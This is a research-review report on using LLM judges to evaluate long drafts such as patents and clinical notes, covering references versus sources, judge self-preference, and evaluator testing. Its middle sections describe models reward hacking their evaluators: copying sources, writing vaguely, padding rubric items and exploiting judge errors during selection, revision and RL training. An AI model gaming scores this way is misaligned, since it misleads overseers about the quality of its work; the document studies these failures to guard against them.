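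### References for documents of 9,000 tokens

The broadest test of references on long documents is LongJudgeBench, from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026; a different Chen and team from *LEXRUBRIC*). It has 1,966 texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgments of them. Each judge was run with nothing added, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. On most tasks, accuracy is the share of text pairs on which the judge and the experts made the same choice. A tie counts as a separate outcome, so a judge can score below 50%.

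Qwen3-Max had the best result. Its average accuracy was 58% with neither a reference nor a rubric, 67% with a reference, and 63% with both. The drop from 67% to 63% came entirely from one task, judging the structure of scientific surveys, where accuracy fell from 82% to 50%.

The figures below help show where references help by averaging the published results of all eight judges for each task, counting Qwen3-32B twice because the team ran it with and without reasoning. The benchmark also has a creative-writing task, but no suitable references exist for it.

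| Task | Nothing added | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer of a long analysis correct? | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Research reports in Chinese, plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports with original layout | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Systematic reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

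The first row, where the task has a checkable final answer, shows by far the largest gain. Experts labeled each answer in that task by whether it matched the reference, so a judge with the reference has the answer key. On the other tasks, a reference changed accuracy by −4 to +8 points.

A reference raises accuracy by an average of 6.0 points across all six rows, but by 1.9 points if the first row is excluded. Qwen3-Max gains 5.4 points and GPT-4o mini 4.7, but GLM-5.1 gains only 0.4 and Kimi K2.6 loses 3.2. Qwen3-Max is no more accurate with both a reference and a rubric (58.8%) than with neither (58.9%).

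The tasks in these five rows are the closest to drafting a patent or a clinical note, and the results suggest that a reference does little to help judges evaluate open-ended documents. A rubric helped somewhat more, by 3.3 points on average, though it made judges worse on survey content. The choice of judge mattered far more than either. Without a reference or rubric, accuracy on these tasks ranged from 36% for GPT-4o mini to 61% for GLM-5.1. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because the surveys cover only 41 topics and the systematic reviews only 90 comparisons.

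### When the judge doesn't know the answer

References are most useful when a judge can't tell on its own whether a statement is true. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages and found that judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human annotations. The judges had to mark answers correct or incorrect, which a reference can settle in a way that it can't settle a choice between two good patent drafts.

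*No Free Labels* (2025) helps explain the over-crediting. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with long answers, and experts assessed the correctness of 1,200 model responses to these and to some general questions. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly. Expert-written references largely removed this problem. Although the answers were long, the experts graded them for correctness rather than choosing among equally valid documents.

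A judge can also misgrade a long report because it lacks knowledge of the subject. In one LongJudgeBench example, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a technology from Anthropic. The 14,000-token answer mostly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85 out of 10, while people gave it 5.37. Technical documentation would have exposed the mistake just as well as a reference answer would, probably with less risk of penalizing a valid alternative.

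Judges without a reference can also be too strict. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given a factual question and an answer, but no supporting material, flagged 54% of the correct answers. When given only the answer, it flagged 20%. The researchers suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer, which it then used as a reference. A judge's mistaken belief can therefore lead it to reject a right answer as well as accept a wrong one.

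A supplied reference doesn't always override what a judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned. Their scores became unreliable, even though their task was only to grade answers against the reference.

### Which judges gain from a reference?

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different Shi and team from *PLAWBENCH*'s) tested references on shorter and more varied tasks. It used five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers to an instruction. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and 11 smaller open models served as judges.

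With the team's own prompts, the judges chose the same answer as people in 73.7% of cases without a reference and 79.1% with one. But two older prompts that included a reference and gave little guidance on using it were only about two points better than their versions without one.

Weaker judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o's rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with references it wrote itself. Better references helped a little more. On one set of deliberately tricky instructions, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own, and 88.4% after people edited the references. All of these judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably gain less from such references.

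Some of the instructions have one right answer and others have many. On the dataset of summaries, the closest to document drafting, a reference raised the smaller judges' average accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5% but did not help GPT-4o (81.0% without it and 80.7% with it). Shi and colleagues also prompt the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That is sensible for a short answer, but in a patent draft it would penalize a variant that the inventor disclosed and the reference omits.

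### A reference beside the source

The studies above compare judging with a reference to judging without one. For a patent or a clinical note, the judge could have the source instead, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* directly compares giving the judge a source with giving it a reference. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the source, a reference, both or neither, and had it judge sentences from news summaries and answers to questions with one correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so 0.5 is chance.

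| Judge receives | News: faulty sentences flagged | News: sound sentences flagged | News: balanced accuracy | Questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the news summaries, the judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither text, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the benefit of having the article. Since summaries differ in which facts they select, the judge probably flagged sentences that the article supports but the reference doesn't cover. The researchers suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they didn't test this.

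On the questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference and so is easy to pass. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the source.

The results held when the researchers repeated the reference conditions twice, but they come from one judge and one dataset for each type of task. The researchers also work for Hosho, an AI company. Still, the contrast fits the LongJudgeBench results. A reference helps when it contains the only acceptable answer, but it can mislead the judge when it is one of many acceptable answers. For example, a patent judge that receives both the disclosure and the granted patent might wrongly flag a feature that is in the disclosure but not in the patent.

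### Records with gaps

Other aids can mislead a judge too. Legal and technical documents often cite rules that later ones have replaced, so a judge may receive a record of which documents are still in force. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that record is incomplete. They used 48 cases in which a new RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, replaced an old one. For each, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old RFC.

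The judge always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record | Record labeled as unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
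|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and the judges didn't comment on most of the errors they missed. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help them catch those errors. When the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges rarely or never did. So Gemini had often detected the conflict but had no suitable way to report it.

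The judges did much better with a complete record, catching all or nearly all of the 48 errors. They also raised fewer false alarms on answers that cited an old document which a newer one had updated but not replaced. Without any record, each judge wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 such answers. With the complete record, three of the four judges flagged none. For every judge except Gemma, a warning about gaps in the record brought back most of the usual false alarms.

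These results suggest keeping the record out of the judge's prompt. A simple program can look up each citation in the record while the judge checks the texts separately. The evaluator then flags an answer if either check finds a problem. On the 48 errors from Shah and colleagues, this combination would have caught 47 with either Gemini or GPT-5.5, compared with 25 and 33, respectively, when the judges had the incomplete record. It would still raise the text-only judge's false alarms, so a reviewer would have to check the flags. The judges also seem to have relied partly on how similar the two documents were, which may work less well for statutes or court decisions than for internet standards.

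A wrong source can mislead a judge as well. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, giving the judge the source for a different question raised false flags from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while giving it the correct source lowered them to 7.5. A program that attaches the wrong disclosure to a patent draft would therefore do more harm than one that attaches nothing.

### What each method costs

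An existing reference, such as a granted patent or a clinician's note, takes almost no effort to use. But its author wrote it for another purpose, so someone should check it against the source first. A new application has no such reference, and writing one means doing the work that the drafting system was supposed to save.

Writing a new reference makes economic sense only if a team reuses it for many drafts. If an attorney needs 10 hours at \$300 an hour, the reference costs \$3,000, and the team would have to use it for 250 drafts of the same invention to bring the cost down to \$12 per draft. Paying annotators to score existing drafts is much cheaper. For part of LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues paid them about \$2,260 to score 640 reports, or roughly \$3.50 per report.

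Language models can write references cheaply. Shi and colleagues paid about \$40 for 60,000 references to use in training, less than a tenth of a cent each. But a reference written by a model may contain that model's mistakes.

A source check requires paying for tokens instead of experts' time. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* lists prices of \$0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and \$5 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table applies these prices to two examples. The first uses the average disclosure and patent in Jiang and colleagues' data, with about 1,800 claims in the draft. The second is a court file of 500,000 tokens and a summary with 100 claims. The figures exclude the cost of the judge's answers.

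| Source check | Input tokens | Cost at \$0.30 | Cost at \$5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, whole draft at once | 12,400 | \$0.004 | \$0.06 |
| Patent, one claim at a time with the full disclosure | 2.3 million | \$0.70 | \$12 |
| Court summary, one claim at a time with the full file | 50 million | \$15 | \$250 |

For court files, retrieving only the relevant passages saves most of this money. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which used short sources, the three sentences nearest to each claim made up 11% of the source. Given only those sentences, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though false flags rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Retrieval from a court file is harder, so the loss there could be larger. For clinical notes, asking a single question about support in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cost \$0.004 per note, about a hundredth of the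 cost of the omission pipeline.

For patents and clinical notes, the source is usually better than a reference, because it is short enough to check with little effort and many different drafts are valid. A reference is better for questions with one correct answer, such as the amount of a damages award or the result of a calculation. Summaries of court files need both the file, to check whether each statement is true, and an expert's checklist or sample summary, to determine which facts matter.

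References can also help a team set up a judge that will later work without them. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend first grading a sample of answers with references to find out how often the judge is too generous without them. For long documents, a few dozen references that an expert has checked against their sources would be more useful for this than thousands of unchecked ones.

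## What goes wrong when drafts are selected or revised to raise a reference-free score?

Checking a draft against its source takes little enough compute that a drafting system can do it many times. The system can keep the highest-scoring of ten versions, revise a draft until the evaluator reports no more faults, or train on the score. A high score is then weaker evidence of quality, because the resulting draft may be better or may just contain something that the evaluator scores too highly.

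### The argument against reference-free metrics

A drafting system has the source but not the reference. It can therefore compute any metric of the form $M(x, y)$ while it works, and search for the draft that maximizes it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

Deutsch and colleagues argue that a reference-free metric is itself a text generator, since adding a search procedure lets it produce documents. They conclude that the best possible system under the metric is the metric's own underlying model. They also conclude that the metric will give higher scores to systems that resemble this model, and lower scores to text that is better but different.

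Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on two translation metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE, and on the summarization metric QuestEval. Prism-src scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model gives it, so they ran that model as a translator. For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with a strong translation system and kept the one with the highest score. This reranking scored 0.478 from German to English, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. For QuestEval, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most.

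Some of the highest-scoring texts were plainly wrong. One German sentence states that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and in the translation optimized for Prism-src, he has "one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4, well above the −1.6 of the correct human translation.

Reference-free metrics often gave human writing low scores. In two collections of news summaries, nearly all the systems had higher QuestEval scores than the human references. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, was less biased against human translations than Prism-src was.

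Deutsch and colleagues then used each metric's top-scoring outputs as references and compared other systems' outputs with them. The resulting scores correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. They conclude that using these metrics is roughly equivalent to comparing a text with a machine-written reference. They recommend reference-free metrics for diagnosing how a system behaves, but not for measuring progress.

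### Does the argument hold?

The form $M(x, y)$ is not a defect in itself. A patent attorney who reads a disclosure and grades a draft is also computing a function of $x$ and $y$, and a system that found the draft the attorney would grade highest would have done its job. The form also doesn't imply a single ideal text, since a perfect support check would give full marks to every draft whose claims all follow from the source, however different the drafts are.

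The harm comes from the metric's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality $Q$, bias $B$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$M(x, y) = Q(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

A draft's score is the sum of its true quality and the evaluator's error, so a search for high scores can increase either one. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Keeping the best-scoring of 16 drafts then raises the score by an average of 12.5 points but the quality by only 6.2. Under these assumptions, the share of the gain that comes from better quality is the square of the correlation between score and quality. The correlation here is 0.71, so the share is about half.

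Selecting drafts with a decent metric therefore still helps, though quality rises less than the scores do. Rare, large scoring errors are more dangerous, because choosing from more drafts can then produce a worse result. If one draft in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it undeserved full marks, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will contain the trick less than 2% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 will contain it 63% of the time.

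The evidence from Deutsch and colleagues is also limited. New human ratings were too expensive, so they judged the optimized outputs with reference-based metrics such as ROUGE and often found them average or worse. But a good summary also gets a low ROUGE score if it selects different facts from the reference. Similarly, a system that outscores a human reference is suspicious only if the reference is better. The high correlations are ambiguous too, since the output of good systems would resemble any good translation. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that Prism-src's bias distorted its rankings.

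The mistranslations show that a search can find a metric's errors, and this evidence doesn't depend on any reference-based metric. A score also can't measure the progress of a system that has already optimized it. A reference offers some protection because the system can't compute a reference-based score for a new document. But training on granted patent claims also raised overlap scores more than it raised quality, so the protection is partial.

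Deutsch and colleagues accept that evaluating some qualities, including a summary's faithfulness to its source, does not obviously require a reference. They would still use reference-free scores only for diagnosis.

### Do judges favor text like their own?

Recent measurements support the claim that evaluators favor models similar to their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models from 2024 judge one another's answers in pairs. Let $P(j, f)$ be the average support that judges from family $j$ give to answers from family $f$. The bias towards a judge's own family is

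$$\text{lift}_f = P(f, f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j, f)$$

The formula compares different judges on the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. All four families supported their own answers more than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix quality with bias. That comparison made the strongest family, Qwen, look heavily biased and the weakest, Yi, look almost neutral.

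The judges' preference was closely related to how predictable the text was to them. On average, a judge gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from its own family and 0.25 in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, but the preference resembles the bias in Prism-src, which explicitly rewards text to which its model assigns a high probability.

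The bias also appears in much newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the model names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was about as large without a rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names offers little protection.

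Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which judges were right. A model would be justified in ranking its own answer higher if it had factual information the other models lacked.

Objective criteria avoid this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. When a program failed a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program. Such errors were rare, though, because GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On the instruction-following criteria, the bias was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among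 five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some of this apparent favoritism may come from hard questions, because a model that gets one wrong will probably also misjudge other wrong answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers one from an equally capable model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own, even if the label was false.

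If the drafting model misreads a technical term in a disclosure, a judge model from the same family may misread it too and miss the error. A judge from another family is safer, although different families also share some errors.

### Cheap ways to a high score

A drafting system can also satisfy a source-anchored check without writing a good document.

| Shortcut | Why it scores well | Counter |
|---|---|---|
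| Copy the source | Every statement has support, and nothing is missing | A length limit, a limit on copied text, and a rubric for structure |
| Write very little | A few safe statements are easy to support | A coverage check |
| Stay vague | "The dose was adjusted" is true of many doses | Required facts with their exact values |
| Include every detail | Nothing is missing | A length limit, and low weights for minor facts |

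Copying is the hardest problem to prevent, because a pasted transcript scores 100% on both support and coverage. A length limit prevents it in clinical notes but not in patent applications, which are much longer than the disclosures they are based on. Patent drafts need a separate check that they contain proper patent claims and explain how to build the invention.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses an eligibility test to disqualify answers that say too little (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports all its claims and it adequately addresses the request. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the response says only that the company "faced challenges". That statement is supported but useless, so the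 test disqualifies the response.

The eligibility test lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. It probably catches only the worst responses. Based on the published error rates, the three judges appear to have individually missed between 63% and 81% of inadequate responses in a trial. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it, so the test would miss at least 81%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to keep the focus on whether the source supports the response.

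The latest version, FACTS Grounding v2, appears in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). It keeps the requests and the eligibility test but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The researchers tested how well these judges check support on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed |
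|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

These judges may be good enough to compare models that have not been trained against them. But a system that searched for responses the judges pass could exploit their many errors.

### Training on source support

Training makes shortcuts more likely because it reinforces whatever earned a high score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. They used GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

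The reward favors copying. If $c$ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied sentences and of those it writes itself, then

$$R = s_a + c\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In a set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences lacked support. At these rates, raising the copied share from 30% to 80% increases the reward from 91% to 96%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

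The results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions show how training exploited this. A sentence is empty if the question alone is enough to support it. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that the responses contained.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
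| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model gave answers that were almost perfectly supported, but they were about 14 words long and mostly copied. Penalizing copying stopped this, but the model then refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

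Pham and colleagues therefore give a sentence credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. They also score each sentence separately, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from good sentences around it.

The training was tested on four models and five sets of questions, using evaluators that had played no part in it. Among sentences the models wrote themselves, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. People who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. Two LLM judges rated the overall quality of the answers about the same as before.

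The method still has a loophole, because it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. The trained models also refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. A drafting system that also refused less often might fill a gap in an inventor's disclosure instead of asking about it. The copying rule would also need exceptions for patents and clinical notes, where copying a measurement or definition exactly is often right.

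### Training on a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges that apply the rubric badly and, separately, rubrics that leave things out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

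At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or that mentioned a related topic instead of the required fact.

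The rubric's problems remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

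The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A long answer can therefore gain points for every fact it mentions and lose little for the false ones. Checklists for patents and clinical notes have the same weakness if they list only what a draft should contain.

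All these verdicts come from LLMs, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each type of training only once. But the judges' usual bias towards longer answers probably doesn't explain their preference for the original answers, which were shorter. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 positions.

A second evaluator can detect the problem during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another family grades the model's answers every 20 steps alongside the training judge. If the training judge were just too generous by a constant amount, the two judges' scores would rise and fall together. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit its errors. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* varies the criteria during training so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list.

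### Revising patents with a judge's feedback

Revision can adapt a draft to the judge even though it doesn't change the drafting model. Koike-Akino and colleagues tested this on nine inventions with GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning. In each round, the drafting agent received either the judge's report on its previous draft or just a request to improve it. The judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

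| Reasoning | First draft | Round 4, with the judge's report | Round 4, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("Instant") | 5.43 | 6.71 | 6.33 |
| High ("Extra-High") | 6.26 | 7.18 | 6.73 |

With the judge's report as feedback, the low-reasoning agent nearly matched the high-reasoning agent that had revised without it. However, the low-reasoning agent gained 0.90 points from revising without the report, and the report added only another 0.38.

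The drafting agent had the technical report on the invention, but the study's formula for the judge includes only the draft and its figures. The judge therefore has the form $M(y)$, and some of the gain may come from variants that the drafting agent invented.

A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts on the same five qualities:

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus attorney's |
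|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to a patent examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation is respectable, but it comes mainly from the figures and the disclosure. The judge's scores are a poor guide to which drafts have stronger patent claims or would better survive examination, the two qualities that matter most to the patent's value. A drafting agent could therefore raise its overall score with better figures and more detail without strengthening the patent claims.

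These correlations are imprecise because they come from one attorney and 22 drafts. The true value for resilience could plausibly be as high as 0.45. The correlation for claim strength may also be low partly because the scores varied little. The judge and the attorney differed by only 0.32 points on average, so they must have given most drafts similar marks.

The judge also rated most AI drafts above those of a skilled human drafter, particularly on disclosure and figures. Its scores exceeded the attorney's by the most on these two qualities, so the AI's advantage may be partly due to the judge's error. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that rising scores don't establish that an attorney would find the drafts better.

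A safer revision loop would use two evaluators. The first can suggest changes, while the second, from another model family, compares each new draft with the disclosure. The drafting agent's prompt should not include the second evaluator's scores. If the first evaluator's scores keep rising and the second's don't, further revision is probably a waste of time. Questions about new technical details should go to the inventor before the next round, since later drafts may build on those details.

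## How can an evaluator be tested when there is no answer key?

To test an evaluator, a team needs drafts whose faults it already knows. It can have experts judge real drafts or plant errors in sound ones. An evaluator can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Agreement with experts

Expert judgments cover the faults in real drafts, including ones nobody thought to test for. But experts disagree, which limits how closely any evaluator can match their judgments. Suppose two experts pass or fail each draft, and each is independently right 89% of the time. They will agree on about 80% of drafts, and even a perfect evaluator will agree with either of them on only 89%.

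Agreement is lower for open-ended reports. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports from six AI systems, three at a time, with ties allowed. When two experts ranked the same reports, they agreed on only 55% of the pairs, though a more lenient rule for ties raised the published figure to 83%. The benchmark's LLM judge agreed with the experts on 52%. It did almost as well as a second expert, but because the experts disagreed so often, that is weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

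The results also depend on what the experts assess. The judge's coverage score matched experts' overall preferences on 25% of pairs, but their coverage ratings on 58%. An overall preference is therefore a poor test of a coverage check, although this comparison used only 60 pairs.

Agreement also depends on the human rater's expertise. The judge's overall score agreed with experts' preferences on 65% of pairs when the questions were close to the experts' field, and on 57% when the experts had written the questions about their own research. A judge that agrees with a general patent attorney may therefore agree less with a specialist in the invention's field.

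Experts can also share blind spots. If an evaluator finds an omission that the experts overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Expert labels are expensive. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes at an average of \$31 an hour, so the 400 rankings in the main test must have cost about \$10,000. The annotations for Dou and colleagues' legal evaluator took 160 hours and included 5,442 labels for individual checklist items. Their annotators did the same tasks as the evaluator instead of marking its answers right or wrong, so other researchers can test a new evaluator on the same labels.

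### Planted errors

A tester who plants an error in a draft knows exactly what is wrong and can compare the evaluator's verdicts on the draft with and without it. The tester also has to check that the error took effect, since a fact removed from one section may still appear in another.

Real faults can be harder to detect than planted ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best of the eight ordinary judge designs gave the faulty copy the lower score in 94% of pairs with planted additions or alterations, but in only 83% of pairs from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labeled by physicians. MEDEC has no transcripts to check against, which may explain part of the drop. Real notes also tend to have several faults at once. The omission pipeline found 2.0 missing facts per real note and 1.1 per test note.

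Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they think of. Planted errors are therefore best for finding which known types of error an evaluator misses, while real drafts labeled by experts are best for estimating how often it will be right in use.

### Ranking systems and ranking drafts

An evaluator can be good at ranking drafting systems but bad at ranking individual drafts. Suppose every draft from one system is three points better than every draft from another, and the evaluator's error on a single draft has a standard deviation of ten points. Given one draft from each system, the evaluator scores the better one higher 58% of the time. If it scores 100 drafts from each, the better system gets the higher average 98% of the time.

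Averaging reduces random error but does not remove a consistent preference for one system. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the Kendall correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.40 across systems and 0.25 across individual reports. The experts tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the judge did. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rose to 0.70. With so few systems, disagreement about one of them can change the correlation a lot. Agreement was also higher when the systems differed clearly in quality, as with BLEU in translation.

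### Correlation and calibration

A judge whose scores correlate well with an expert's can still be poorly calibrated, like Koike-Akino and colleagues' patent judge, whose scores were too high. Such a judge can still compare systems fairly if it overrates them all by the same amount, but not if its error differs between systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data. A student changes the instructions of an AI interview coach to make its feedback shorter and plainer, which improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. Because the judge gives higher scores to long answers, its scores on 60 transcripts show almost no difference (−0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98).

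The usual check would not reveal this problem, because the judge's agreement with human ratings is 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A correction based on 15 human-labeled transcripts per version gives an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo also simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a statistical test should report a difference 5% of the time. With raw judge scores on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors hide a noisy judge's bias, while a consistent judge's bias looks like a real difference. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings 37% of the time.

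### Comparing two copies or flagging one

Testing an evaluator on pairs of drafts, one faulty and one correct, can make it look much better than it is in practice. Suppose a judge's scores for complete consultation notes have a standard deviation of 2 points, because some consultations are harder to write up than others. If leaving out a fact always lowers a note's score by 0.5 points, the judge will rank every pair correctly. But a user has only one version of each note. With a pass mark that fails 10% of complete notes, only 15% of notes with an omission fail.

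A more realistic measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a faulty note scores lower than a randomly chosen sound one, which need not be its twin. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. In the example, the judge orders every pair of twins correctly, but the AUC is 57%. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best of the eight designs ordered 63.4% of the omission pairs correctly, but its AUC was 57.5%.

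A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. On the MEDEC texts, asking the judge to check completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC hardly changed, because the judge was flagging more texts of both kinds and was little better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. In the study, a detector therefore counts as usable only if it flags faulty notes more often than sound ones by more than chance would explain and its false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

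### How serious is a fault?

The share of "critical" omissions that an evaluator is reported to find depends on who decides what is critical. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models graded the importance of clinical details without written rules and agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66.

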